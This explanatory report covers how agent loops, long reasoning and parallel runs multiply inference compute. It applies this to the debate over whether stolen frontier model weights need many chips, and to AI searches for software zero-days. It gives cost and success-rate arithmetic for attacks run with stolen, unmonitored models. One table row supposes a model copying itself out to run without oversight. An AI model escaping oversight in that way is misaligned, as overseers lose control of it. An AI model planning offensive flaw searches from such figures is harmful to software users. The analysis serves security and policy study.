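# How agents and long reasoning multiply the compute needed for each use of a frontier model

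## What one use of a model costs, and how agents multiply it

A large language model is a program that reads text and continues it. Its weights, the numbers that its developers adjusted during training, store what it has learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computer chips can run the model. Developers train a model once, but each use requires further computation to read the request and write a reply, which engineers call inference compute.

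The size of this cost matters in a debate about what happens if someone steals the weights of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day. According to the few-copies argument, the model's most valuable uses, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software, are so few that a handful of running copies would cover them. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) was early to set out the opposing view, that the thief avoids the cost of training but still has to pay for inference, which costs more than training at any large scale. Both views depend on whether a use that looks cheap because it is rare stays cheap when an agent needs millions of tokens for it.

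### Reading, writing and running copies

A token is the unit of text that a model reads or writes, roughly three quarters of an English word. Every request has an input (the instructions, any documents and the conversation so far) and an output (the text the model writes). The model's context is all the text available to it at a given moment.

Output tokens cost more than input tokens, and the research group Epoch AI explains why in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). When a model reads its input, a stage called "prefill", it processes all the tokens in parallel and stores intermediate results for each in the KV cache, so that later tokens can refer back to them without repeating the work. When it writes, a stage called "decode", it produces one token at a time, and for each one the chips must fetch the model's weights and the stored cache from memory again. Both stages need similar arithmetic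 per token, with a multiplication and an addition for every weight in use, plus a part that grows with the length of the context. Writing is slow and expensive because so much data has to be moved. OpenAI's *Pricing* lists GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and Anthropic's *Prompt caching* gives the same two prices for Claude Fable 5.1.

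A running copy is one set of weights loaded on enough chips to answer requests, and it can serve many agents at once. The chips do the same work to fetch the weights for one conversation as for several hundred, so operators batch conversations together and produce the next token for each of them in a single step. In Epoch AI's calculation for Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights, a rack of 72 chips gains output from each added user up to about 870 users, if each has a context of 8,000 tokens. At 25,000 tokens, the gains stop at about 130 users. A few copies may therefore run hundreds of agents, or many fewer once their contexts grow long. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) shows that a batch below the efficient size uses more chip time per token without making replies faster. An operator who runs a single agent on a whole copy therefore wastes most of the chips' capacity.

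### Three multipliers

The baseline here is a chat answer with 2,000 tokens of input and 1,000 tokens of output. It differs in three ways from the uses discussed in the debate about theft.

Current models write out intermediate reasoning steps before they answer. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* puts the length of this reasoning at a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem, and OpenAI bills these tokens as output. A model that reasons for 30,000 tokens before a 1,000-token answer writes 31 times as much as one that answers immediately. At Astra's price, this raises the cost of the output from $0.05 to $1.55.

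An agent is a model that works in a loop: it reads its context, writes something, perhaps calls a tool such as a command line, and gets the tool's result back as new input. Each pass through the loop is a turn, and the software that runs the loop is the scaffold. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) published logs of about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. The average session had 74 turns that followed a tool's result rather than a human message, and the longest one percent had more than 1,100. In the median turn, the model wrote 214 tokens, because frequent tool calls break its reasoning into short pieces, and it had about 119,000 tokens of earlier context.

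Because of that imbalance, agents use far more tokens in total than chat does. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight frontier models as agents on 500 real software problems. The agents used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a single-round reasoning problem about code and about 1,200 times as many as a multi-round chat about code, and most of the extra tokens were input. *CacheWise* (2026) similarly found, in logs from one laboratory's own users, that coding agents had about 21 times as much input per output token as chatbots.

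The last multiplier is parallel attempts. Because an agent may fail, a person who needs only one success can start many independent runs at the same goal. OpenAI's o3, an early reasoning model, is an extreme example. According to the blog Strange Loop Canon, o3 used 33 million tokens on a set of 100 visual puzzles in its low-compute mode and 5.7 billion in its high-compute mode, at about 55,000 tokens per chain of reasoning. That works out to six chains per puzzle in the first mode and roughly a thousand in the second. Some people now routinely run several agents at once at work. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by June 2026 the heaviest one percent of Codex users on its own staff regularly used more than 60 hours of agent turns in a day, which is possible only with several agents running in parallel.

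Put together, the multipliers give a simple formula:

**total tokens = targets × attempts × tokens per attempt**

Targets are the separate things someone wants done, attempts are the runs at each target, and the last term includes both long reasoning and many turns. That term has to be an average, which can be far from the typical case. In the logs of Zhu and colleagues, the median session cost $0.61 at list prices, but a few very long sessions raised the mean to $9.70. Multiplying by the median would therefore underestimate the total by a factor of about 16. Token use also varies when the same task is repeated. Bai and colleagues found that runs on one problem differed by up to 30 times in total tokens, though on average the most expensive of four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest.

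### A run of 200 turns

Why does the last term grow so large? Consider an agent that starts with 10,000 tokens of context, adds 2,000 per turn and runs for 200 turns. (The additions are realistic. In the *TraceLab* logs the context grew by about 1,700 tokens per turn for Claude Code and 1,800 for Codex.) The model keeps no memory between turns, so the scaffold sends the whole history every time. Turn 1 reads 10,000 tokens, turn 2 reads 12,000, and turn 200 reads 408,000. With N turns, a starting context S and an addition A per turn, the total input is

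N × S + A × N(N − 1)/2

which here comes to 2 million plus 39.8 million, or 41.8 million tokens. Only 408,000 of them are new. The other 41.4 million are text that the model has already read at least once.

The second part of the formula grows with the square of the number of turns, as *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) also notes. (Bai and colleagues call the growth "exponential", which is too strong if the additions stay constant.) An agent that runs for 400 turns reads 163.6 million tokens, almost four times as many as one that runs for 200. Early text adds more to the total than late text, because a token added to the prompt "is paid again at every later turn" (*Context Has a Price*, 2026). If the agent opens a 2,000-token file at turn 10 of a 200-turn run, the model reads that file another 190 times, which adds 380,000 tokens whether or not the file turns out to matter.

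Every model has a context limit, which caps this growth. When an agent nears the limit, the scaffold replaces the history with a short summary, a step called compaction. In the example, compacting the context back to 10,000 tokens halfway through would cut the total from 41.8 million tokens to 21.8 million. Zhu and colleagues found compaction in just under 10% of sessions, mostly long ones, where it saves the most.

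### What caching saves

A server can avoid processing the same history 200 times by storing the intermediate results from reading it. These results depend only on the text itself and what came before it, so the server can reuse them as long as the beginning of the context stays exactly the same. Text reused in this way is called cached input. For a growing conversation, Anthropic says its system stores everything in the first request, then at each later request finds the longest beginning it has already stored, reads that back and processes only the rest. Stored results expire after five minutes without use, and if text early in the context changes, the results for everything after it can't be reused. With perfect caching, the chips in the example process 408,000 tokens once and read back stored results for the other 41.4 million.

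Real agents come fairly close. In the *TraceLab* logs, 95.7% of input came from the cache, and the misses mostly followed a pause in which a human was reading or typing. Those misses still made the servers reprocess 3.8 tokens for every token of new text. An agent that runs with no human in the loop should reuse more of its input. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* found that reuse fell to 1% or lower in applications whose scaffold reorders the context at every turn, including deep-research tools.

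Caching does not depend on a large AI company either, so a thief with stolen weights could use it. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) compares a period of coding with Claude over the cloud to a period with GLM, an open model, on local machines. The local server ran vLLM, which is free software, and took 86.4% of its 900 million input tokens from the cache.

Reusing cached input takes less compute than processing fresh input, but the stored results take up memory for as long as the run lasts, and the model still has to read them for every token it writes. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) estimates that this reading took 73% and 86% of the writing time for two mid-sized open models, on contexts of up to 244,000 tokens. Newer designs store much less per token, but contexts keep getting longer, and the same paper estimates that the share is still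 56 to 97% for several of these designs at a million tokens.

*Context Has a Price* offers a formula that puts all of this on one scale, with a fresh input token as the unit:

cost = U + c × C + p × O

U, C and O are the numbers of fresh input, cached input and output tokens, and c and p are the prices of a cached token and an output token relative to a fresh one. For the run of 200 turns, suppose the model writes 500 of the 2,000 tokens added each turn. Then U is 408,000, C is 41.4 million and O is 100,000. OpenAI charges a tenth of the input price for cached input on Astra and five times the input price for output, so the run costs as much as about 5 million fresh tokens. Without caching it would cost as much as 42.3 million, so caching saves 88%, close to the 88.6% that *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* calculated for its own Claude bill.

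Here is the same run next to the chat answer:

| Measure | Agent, 200 turns | Chat answer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All input tokens | 41.8 million | 2,000 | 20,900 |
| New input tokens | 408,000 | 2,000 | 204 |
| Output tokens | 100,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Cost with no caching | $423 | $0.07 | about 6,000 |
| Cost at OpenAI's rates for GPT-6 Astra | $50 | $0.07 | about 720 |
| Cost at Anthropic's rates for Claude Fable 5.1 | $19 | $0.07 | about 280 |

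These costs omit both a surcharge of about a dollar for storing new text in the cache and OpenAI's higher rates for long contexts, which would probably apply to the later turns. The last two rows differ only because Anthropic charges a fortieth of the input price for cached input on Fable 5.1, while OpenAI charges a tenth. Companies set prices for many reasons, so prices are at best a rough guide to the chips' work. Re-reading is the largest single cost in both rows. It was also the largest in the real sessions of Zhu and colleagues, where cached input made up 59.5% of the cost and output 11.2%.

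### Why token counts disagree

The first two rows of the table describe the same work but differ a hundredfold because they count tokens differently. Adding up every request gives 41.8 million tokens, while counting each piece of text only once gives 408,000. Both are correct. *FlowPlan* (2026) points out that caching lowers the bill without reducing the number of tokens in each request. A headline about the *TraceLab* logs could likewise use 54.9 billion input tokens with cached input included, 2.34 billion without it, or 187 million output tokens.

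Even a stated counting rule may be ambiguous. *Where Do the Tokens Go?* (Lu and Chen, 2026), a study of agents that look for software flaws, gives its rule as "Cached input is counted once." This could mean that a passage is counted only the first time the model reads it, or that a cached token, which providers list under both input and cached input, is not counted twice in the same request. For the run of 200 turns, the first reading gives 408,000 tokens and the second gives 41.8 million. A token budget, the cap on what an agent may use in one attempt, can be ambiguous in the same way. A cap of ten million tokens is generous if it covers only new text, but it would stop the example agent before its hundredth turn if it also covers text the model rereads.

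Ten targets with 100 attempts each make 1,000 runs, which is few by the standards of a chat service with millions of users. Across these runs, the model reads 41.8 billion tokens, of which 408 million are new. At Astra's rates, with caching, the runs cost about $50,000, as much as 720,000 chat answers.

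## Two views on whether a stolen model needs many chips

Some people think a few running copies of a stolen model would be enough for a thief. They start from the fact that $50,000 for a thousand agent runs looks small next to the cost of training a frontier model, which was reportedly $78 million for GPT-4. Their opponents compare the number of runs a thief wants with the number the thief's own chips can carry out, and the cost of training doesn't affect that comparison.

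### The few-copies argument

A 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND on how AI companies can protect their model weights justifies that focus by listing what a thief would otherwise have to reproduce. Training GPT-4 took thousands of GPU-years (a GPU is the kind of chip that trains and runs these models), and training Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million. The thief would also need the training data, rumoured to exceed ten terabytes for GPT-4, and the developers' improvements to the training method. A thief who already has the weights needs only the model's architecture, which is the layout of its network, and compute for inference. RAND considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, and it put the cost of inference at less than $0.005 per thousand tokens. It therefore calls it "eminently feasible" for the thief to abuse the model without restrictions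 or monitoring.

Sella Nevo, who directs the RAND centre behind the report, discussed it with Luisa Rodriguez in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. He called the compute for inference "negligible" compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars that a thief avoids spending. He added that the developer's defences mostly stop working after a theft, because nobody monitors a model that runs on the thief's machines and further training can remove its safeguards. Rodriguez asked whether a stolen model loses its value once the next generation appears. Nevo thought that might matter if the worry is economic competition between countries. His main worry was that someone would use a model to do something terrible, and the company having a better model a few months later would not prevent that.

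Analysts of export controls, the American restrictions on selling AI chips to China and some other countries, accept much of this. Lennart Heim, also at RAND, says in ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute* that training a model may take tens of thousands of chips, but the result is a file of a few gigabytes or terabytes. Whoever gets the file can "reduce or even bypass the need for GPUs entirely". That can only be true of training, since the thief still needs hardware to run the model. Heim nevertheless thinks that leaks from AI companies undermine the export controls. Just Security notes that the Biden administration's Diffusion Rule of January 2025 proposed controls on model weights as well as on chips.

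Put in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. Training is the expensive part of a frontier model, and whoever steals the weights skips it.
2. Running the model afterwards costs little per token, and the developer can no longer monitor or restrict what it does.
3. One running copy needs a fixed and modest number of chips.
4. The uses that make a theft dangerous are few.
5. One success at such a use can be worth far more than the compute spent on it.

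A handful of copies would therefore give the thief most of what made the model worth stealing.

RAND and Nevo argue for the two claims about cost. The claim about chips follows from how servers work, because the chips have to hold the whole file in memory however many questions the operator asks. Nevo's worry about a single terrible use supports the last two claims, though he doesn't put a number on either.

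RAND's price, which works out to $5 per million tokens, dates from 2024, when a typical answer ran to about a thousand tokens. At that price, the 200-turn agent run described earlier, which reads 41.8 million tokens, would have cost about $209 with no discount for cached input. The $78 million that GPT-4 cost to train would have bought about 370,000 such runs, so using a model still costs far less than training it when the use is an agent run instead of a chat. Calling the cost "negligible" is harder to defend, because the total depends on how many runs the thief needs. Customers also pay the per-token price to a company that keeps its chips busy, while a thief has to own or rent chips and pay for them even when they are half idle.

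Selling public access to a stolen model would need a great many chips. Banerjee considers this among other reasons for theft in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post that its author calls hastily written, and expects it to be unprofitable. Banerjee argues that a state such as Russia couldn't undercut OpenAI because it has too few chips and no economies of scale. This supports the few-copies argument by removing the most obvious mass use, but it relies on the thief's chips being scarce.

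### The heavy-inference argument

The opposing case comes mainly from Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University. Forethought published his essay in February 2025, and he revised it that October as *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) for GovAI, a research centre on AI policy. He was responding to reports from the leading companies suggesting that training models much larger than GPT-4 had brought only modest gains, and to OpenAI's o1, which had shown that a model can score higher on hard mathematics by using more compute on each problem. His argument has four premises.

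1. Developers now raise performance largely by spending more inference compute on each task, while gains from larger training runs have slowed.
2. If inference per task rises 100-fold, the same chips can handle 1% as many tasks.
3. A thief gets the training for free but still pays the full cost of inference.
4. At anything like the scale on which leading companies run their models, inference costs much more than training did.

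Free weights then save the thief only the smaller part of the bill, and what the thief can do with them depends on chips.

The figure of 1% is simple division, but it matters because of what it divides. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, estimated that the chips used to train a frontier model could afterwards run "millions" of copies of it. Ord treats this number as a measure of how hard a new model hits the world on its first day. A 100-fold rise in inference turns millions of copies into tens of thousands. (One can also picture the same number of copies working 100 times more slowly. The amount of work done per day is the same.)

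The claim about scale rests on a short calculation in the Forethought version:

total compute ≈ N × D + post-training + d × N × I

N is the number of weights, D the number of tokens in the main training run, d the number of times the model is used and I the number of tokens per use. Post-training is the later stage that turns a raw predictor of text into a useful assistant. For a model at the level of GPT-4, Ord assumes a trillion weights, ten trillion training tokens and a thousand tokens per answer, ignoring constant factors. Running the model then uses more compute than the main training run once d × I exceeds D, which takes ten billion answers. If each use instead writes 100,000 tokens, as the 200-turn agent does, it takes 100 million uses, or ten for each customer of a service with ten million customers.

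In an interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast, Ord said that using open weights is now "bring your own compute", and that the same applies to a spy who has stolen weights. Nearly all the computation that made a model good used to happen during training, so the weights already held its results. If users now have to supply much of that computation themselves, the weights are worth less to them.

Heim makes a similar point about countries. If a model takes ten seconds to answer rather than one, each user occupies the chips for longer, and a country short of chips might serve one million people instead of ten million. Partly for this reason, *The H20 Problem*, from the think tank Institute for Progress, criticizes American export controls for mostly exempting Nvidia's H20, a chip good at running models. Officials wrote the rules when inference played a small part in frontier AI.

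*Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, a forum post of January 2025, applied the idea to particular thieves before Ord did. OpenAI's o3 had just solved visual puzzles for about $3,000 each in its most expensive mode, and the post expected frontier models to cost about a thousand times more to deploy than people had assumed. It argued that a terrorist group with stolen weights would struggle to pay for much output. If a state stole a rival's weights, whichever of the two had more chips and electricity could still outcompete the other. The post also described a drawback for defenders. A model that owes its ability to long reasoning can be smaller than one that owes it to training, which would make it easier to steal under one proposed defence, a cap on how much data can leave the data centre.

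One objection to this line of argument is that training may still be growing. Ord's conclusion that the value of stealing weights stops rising supposes that training stays at the level of GPT-4 (GPT-5 in the October version) while inference grows. Heim thinks training and inference grow together. If training runs keep getting larger, a thief avoids a larger training cost each year, even though each use also costs more. Ord is unsure whether growth in training has stopped or only slowed, and in October he qualified his conclusion to say that heavy inference "somewhat" reduces the value of securing weights.

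The writer Gwern raised the other objection in a reply to the forum post. A developer can run expensive searches, keep the correct answers and train the next model to produce them directly, which is called distillation. The user's cost for a given level of ability then falls again, from perhaps 100 times the old level to ten times and eventually below it. Whoever steals the later model benefits from all that inference, because the developer has already done it and stored the result in the weights.

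Ord discusses the same process at length, using DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero as his main example. With thousands of calls to its network for each move, the program reached a rating of 5,185, when the best human players were in the low 3,000s. Without search, the same network still rated 3,055, about the level of a professional. A thief with its weights and hardly any compute would therefore have had a professional-level player, but would have needed the compute for search to get one that no human could beat. As of October 2025, Ord had seen no sign that a company had repeated this success with language models, so it remains unclear how much of the compute used for reasoning can be replaced by training its results into the weights.

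### Volume and single tasks

In the October version, Ord added a reservation that the February discussion of stolen weights lacked. Some thieves have no interest in running a model at scale and want high performance on only a few tasks. His example is finding the information needed to obtain chemical or biological weapons. Heavy inference may help these thieves, because extra compute raises weaker models to the level the task requires, which makes more models worth stealing.

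Forethought's version gives the rule of thumb that a tenfold increase in inference is worth about a fivefold increase in training compute. On Ord's rough figures, a model trained with 10^24 operations and given 10,000 times the usual inference might perform like one trained with 10^27. A thief with one task could afford that much inference, though no company could afford it for all its customers. If the usual answer is a thousand tokens, 10,000 times as many is ten million, which would cost $500 even at GPT-6 Astra's output price.

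In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord was less sure that this would help anyone. He said that an actor with enough compute to turn a weak model into a strong one could have trained a strong one in the first place. His own calculation shows that this objection holds only for an actor who wants the improvement on every task. In the appendix to the Forethought essay, he writes that someone with only one question could let the model generate trillions of tokens before the compute used became noticeable beside that of training. In his example, ten million tokens is a millionth of the training run.

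A firmer limit is that a model can't always use the extra compute. Ord notes that current techniques often reach a plateau that more compute can't overcome, and that models lose track of very long reasoning unless developers train them to follow it. That training changes the weights, so a thief who wants to use a lot of compute on one task has a reason to steal the newest model instead of an old one. To that extent, heavy inference makes frontier weights more valuable to steal.

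The gain also depends on the task. According to Ord, extra inference helps most with tasks that take people a long time and many steps, and whose solutions can be checked objectively, as in some mathematics and programming. Searching software for flaws fits this description well, because a program can often test whether a suspected flaw is real. Ord's own example, asking a model about weapons, fits less well, because the user has no quick way to test whether the hundredth answer is better than the first. The reservation is therefore strongest for weapons, the main example in the few-copies argument.

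The heavy-inference argument contains two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that a thief with a fixed number of chips can do fewer things when each one takes more compute. This is arithmetic, and the other side can accept it. The second is that a thief with few chips can't complete even one of the most valuable uses. Ord doesn't make this second claim, and his reservation counts against it. The forum post moves from the first claim to the second without argument. It says that a small group could not pay for "much model output", which is about volume, and elsewhere that a stolen model would be hard to do anything with unless the thief is very wealthy, which is about single tasks. A group that wants to carry out one attack may not need much output.

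Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, raised the same distinction with Heim. He suggested that if the concern is the infrastructure to run a model for a million different purposes, then export controls are more about a country's productivity than about particular military or security uses. Heim had just said that it is hard to build a policy around particular abilities when each becomes easier to get over time. He replied to Miller that it depends. He said the reasoning behind the controls had changed since 2022, and the latest revision covered high-bandwidth memory, which matters more for running models than for training them. He also thought chips would probably be a major constraint on highly advanced agents but not on many simpler ones. At the time, he counted agents in general among the applications that need less compute, but later measurements of agents' token use make that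 view hard to maintain.

The reasons for theft that Banerjee lists depend on volume to different degrees. The right-hand column is an inference from the nature of each use, since the list contains no compute estimates.

| Reason for stealing weights | What the thief would have to run |
|---|---|
| Sell access to the public | Millions of uses a day |
| Speed up the thief's own AI research | Many agents for months |
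| Misuse it with the safeguards removed | Anything from a few tasks (developing a weapon) to a vast number (mass surveillance) |
| Learn the developer's trade secrets | A modest number of prompts |
| Sell the weights to another state | Almost nothing, though the buyer needs chips |
| Publish the weights for ideological reasons | Nothing |
| The model copies itself out to run without oversight | At least one copy, and more if it has large aims |

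The claim about volume applies most strongly to a state that wants to speed up its own AI research. Banerjee imagines a thief who overtakes the leader by stealing an unreleased model that makes research five times faster. But the benefit of AI research assistants is proportional to how many a country can run. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's, so China would have far fewer assistants even with the same weights. The ratio hardly matters for a single operation by an intelligence service, because a sixteenth of America's computing power is still far more than a handful of copies needs. Among possible thieves, only a small criminal or terrorist group might have too few chips for even one valuable task.

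For such a group, much depends on what counts as one task. "Find a serious flaw in this program" is a single use under the few-copies argument, but it may take hundreds of attempts by agents that each read tens of millions of tokens. A thief who doesn't know which program has a flaw may also have to try many programs. The few-copies argument limits only the number of goals, so a single goal can still require a large amount of compute if the terms in the earlier formula (targets × attempts × tokens per attempt) are large enough.

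### Where the views part

Four disagreements remain, and all of them are open to measurement.

1. *Cost per task.* RAND gives half a cent for a thousand tokens, and the forum post gives $3,000 for one puzzle, which is 600,000 times as much. Both figures describe real systems of their time, but neither is the cost of something a thief would want. The useful figure is the cost of one success, such as a confirmed flaw in widely used software, with all the failed attempts included.

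2. *Returns to larger budgets.* Suppose success levels off after a modest number of tokens. A small cluster then achieves nearly as much as a large one, and the few-copies argument gains. If success keeps climbing as the budget grows, whoever has more chips can do things that others can't. Gwern expects the benefits of search to flatten quickly, after which only a better model helps. Ord expects plateaus too, but he points to o3, which could use 10,000 times as much compute as OpenAI's smallest reasoning model, as a sign that developers are pushing them further out. Continued returns would favour both sides in different ways, because they would also let a patient thief do more with a weaker model.

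3. *Chips and time required.* The few-copies argument treats the hardware as fixed by the size of the weights. That gives the minimum for starting the model at all, but how long the work takes depends on how many agents one copy can serve, and this number drops as their contexts grow. Time can partly replace chips. A thief whose copies can run ten agents at once needs a hundred rounds to finish a thousand runs, which may be acceptable to someone with a year to spare and useless to someone who has to finish before the software's makers fix the flaw.

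4. *The trend in cost.* Heim expects a given ability to need less compute as the technology improves, so that a task that once took 500 GPU-hours might take 100. The forum post put the fall in inference costs at about tenfold a year, which would bring its $3,000 puzzle down to $30 in two years. Ord agrees that costs fall but expects them to reach a floor at some unknown level. Epoch AI thinks that access to the very best models may become more expensive while small, cheap models catch up with today's frontier. For a thief it matters where the savings come from. Cheaper chips and better serving software reduce the cost of running stolen weights. Savings that come from newer, more efficient models do nothing for someone who holds an old one, unless the thief steals again or a developer publishes an equally good model that anyone can download.

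## What it costs to search software for unknown vulnerabilities

The cost per success, counting failed attempts, is easiest to measure in the search for software flaws, because AI companies, academics and the American government have all published costs for it. A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an attacker can use, and a zero-day is a vulnerability that the program's makers don't know about. Published costs per flaw range from 22 cents to $20,000. Much of the variation comes from how much of the search someone had done before the model started.

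### Anthropic's searches with Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected partners because of the model's skill at attacking software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), published the same day, described how the company had used the model to look for zero-days in open-source programs. The cost figures are Anthropic's own. Software makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws it had found at the time, so outsiders could inspect only a handful of the results.

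In this simple scaffold, each agent worked in a container that was cut off from the internet and held the program and its source code. Its one-paragraph prompt was essentially a request to find a security vulnerability. The agent read code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to test the guess, and then either wrote a bug report or stated that it had found nothing. To stop hundreds of agents from finding the same bug, the team told each one to concentrate on a different file. The model had already scored every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting bugs, and the order ran from files that handle data from the internet to files that only define constants. Another agent then judged whether each reported bug was real and important.

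About a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 in total. The most serious flaw they found had gone unnoticed for 27 years and lets an attacker crash a machine over the network. The runs produced several dozen other findings. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a program that most large video services rely on, cost about $10,000 and found several important flaws.

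The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, was a harder target. Several thousand scans found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but the model couldn't turn any of them into a working remote exploit. It did write working exploits for an attacker who already has an ordinary account on the machine. Carlini and colleagues give no price for these scans. At the OpenBSD average of $20 a run, 3,000 scans would have cost $60,000.

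Each of those searches concentrated on one program. Anthropic also has a broader test, with a single run on each of about 7,000 entry points, the places where outside data enters a program, in roughly a thousand open-source projects. The team grades the worst crash from each run on a five-tier scale, from a basic crash at tier 1 to one that gives an attacker complete control of the program at tier 5. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes in the lowest two tiers and reached tier 5 on ten targets. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, produced roughly 250 to 275 crashes in the lowest two tiers and never got past tier 3.

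Ten of the 7,000 runs succeeded, or one in 700. That rate matters to an attacker willing to break into any program, but an attacker targeting one particular program can use only its entry points, about seven on average, and would have to make many runs at each.

### Why the $50 figure misleads

The run that found the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw cost under $50. Carlini and colleagues warn that this number "only makes sense with full hindsight", because nobody can tell in advance which run will succeed. Including the other 999 runs, finding the flaw cost close to $20,000, or a few hundred dollars per finding if the several dozen other findings count equally.

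The arithmetic of parallel attempts is short. If every run has the same chance p of success, and the runs are independent, then all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is

**1 − (1 − p)^n**

Suppose that a run costs $20 and that its probability of success, p, is 0.001, as one success in a thousand runs suggests. The chance that n runs all fail is 0.999^n, so a searcher who spends $20,000 on a thousand runs has a 37% chance of finding nothing. Reducing that chance to 5% takes ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, or about 3,000 runs, which cost $60,000. For any small p, a 95% chance of at least one success takes roughly 3/p runs.

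The estimate of p is very weak because it rests on one success in a thousand runs. Its standard 95% confidence interval stretches from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180, and across that range the cost of a 95% chance of success falls from $2.4 million to about $11,000. Anthropic's wide test gives a firmer rate, because ten successes in 7,000 runs put the chance between about 1 in 1,500 and 1 in 380. The team wrote about OpenBSD because the flaw was striking, so one in a thousand is probably too optimistic for a program chosen in advance.

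The assumption of independent, identical runs is also wrong when each agent gets its own file. If one of a program's 1,000 files has a flaw that any agent working on that file will find, an operator who picks files at random has p = 0.001 and needs the 3,000 runs. An operator who goes through the files one by one will find the flaw within 1,000 runs, for at most $20,000, or $2,000 if the scoring puts the right file in the top tenth. If an agent on the right file notices the flaw only half the time, five passes through all the files cost $100,000 and give a 97% chance of finding it.

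The cost therefore depends on how well the scaffold narrows down the places to look and how often the model recognises a flaw in the code it is reading. If the model never recognises the flaw, more runs are wasted. The Linux scans may be such a case. Their 3,000 runs without a success are consistent with an impossible task, but the same result would occur 5% of the time if each run had a 0.001 probability of success.

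The $20,000 leaves out the expense of checking the model's reports for false alarms. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* points out that nobody outside Anthropic knows the rate of false alarms in the model's unfiltered output. This hardly matters for errors in how a program handles memory, because a testing tool can confirm them automatically, and Anthropic's team says it saw no false alarms of this kind in FFmpeg. Mistakes in a program's logic, such as a login that someone can bypass, have no automatic test. Anthropic hired security contractors to check reports by hand. They agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports, but those reports had already passed the model's own filter. A thief would also need to have reports checked, which takes skilled labour more than chips.

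### Where the tokens go

Anthropic's account gives costs in dollars but no token counts. The October 2026 study by Lu and Chen gives both, for an easier task. It uses CyberGym, a benchmark of real flaws in open-source programs written in C and C++. The agent gets the vulnerable program, an entry point from which the flaw can be reached and some guidance on the input format, but no description of the flaw. To succeed, it must produce an input that crashes the program within two hours.

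The study covers four agents on the same ten tasks. Each agent did every task once in each of five setups, one without help and four with different methods intended to save tokens, for a total of 200 runs. The runs used 776.6 million tokens, an average of 3.9 million each. Averages for the 20 combinations of agent and setup range from about 1.0 million to 14.5 million tokens per task.

The number of turns shows that this study's token total includes the text that the model rereads each turn, a point that its rule for cached input left ambiguous, as noted earlier. The 200 runs contain 32,924 turns, so a turn accounts for about 24,000 tokens, more than ten times what a coding agent typically adds to its context in a turn. The authors also confirm that their token shares include the history. These agents averaged 165 turns per run, close to the 200 turns of the agent described earlier, but their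 contexts were much shorter, so they used less than a tenth as many tokens.

Locating and understanding code took 43.1% of the tokens, and reasoning about the flaw and how to trigger it took another 17.3%, for a total of 60.4%. The total is more reliable than the split, because a check of the study's automatic labels moved about 3,000 turns from the first activity to the second. That change nearly quadrupled the share for reasoning but left the total almost unchanged.

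In the 67 unsuccessful runs, the researchers attributed 40% of the blame to errors in reasoning about the flaw and 28% to errors in understanding the code. Agents spend most of their tokens on reading, but they fail more often because they can't work out what would trigger the flaw than because they misunderstand the code. The records of 38 failed runs contain no sign that the agent ever got feedback from testing an input.

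### What the scaffold changes

Three of the four agents ran on the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the differences between them come mainly from the scaffold. The fourth, Codex, used OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Without any of the token-saving methods, the results for the ten tasks were these:

| Scaffold | Model | Tasks solved | Total cost | Cost per solved task | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 10 | $8.58 | $0.86 | 1.9 hours |
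| EnIGMA | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5 | $21.06 | $4.21 | 10.8 hours |
| Cybench | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5 | $49.34 | $9.87 | 13.5 hours |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 8 | $21.43 | $2.68 | 3.6 hours |

With the same model, the cost per solved task varies more than elevenfold between scaffolds. Lu and Chen suspect that part of the difference comes from how EnIGMA and Cybench shorten their history. Both cut off old text, which can remove something the agent still needs and force it to repeat the analysis. Their experiment can't isolate this cause, and with only one run per task, it also can't separate a scaffold's effect from luck. Still, the difference between ten solved tasks and five is large, and the cheapest scaffold also solved the most tasks. Someone who stole the model's weights could need ten times as many chips with a poor scaffold as with a good one.

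Adding a token-saving method to an existing agent helped much less. The four methods compress the history, use a separate analysis to suggest likely flaws, tell the agent which parts of the program its inputs reach, or give it a map of the code. Each of 160 runs with one of these methods was paired with a matching run without it. Both runs succeeded and the assisted one cost less in only 39 pairs (24.4%). The agent succeeded only without the method in 21 pairs, and only with it in 14. All four methods made OpenCode more expensive, by 18 to 31%. Often the extra information was about the wrong part of the problem, and sometimes a helper model cost more than it saved.

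The researchers then built a method that records how input data reaches a suspect piece of code. On 20 new tasks, it cut costs by 18.0% for Codex and 23.7% for OpenCode without lowering success. These savings are small compared with the elevenfold difference between scaffolds.

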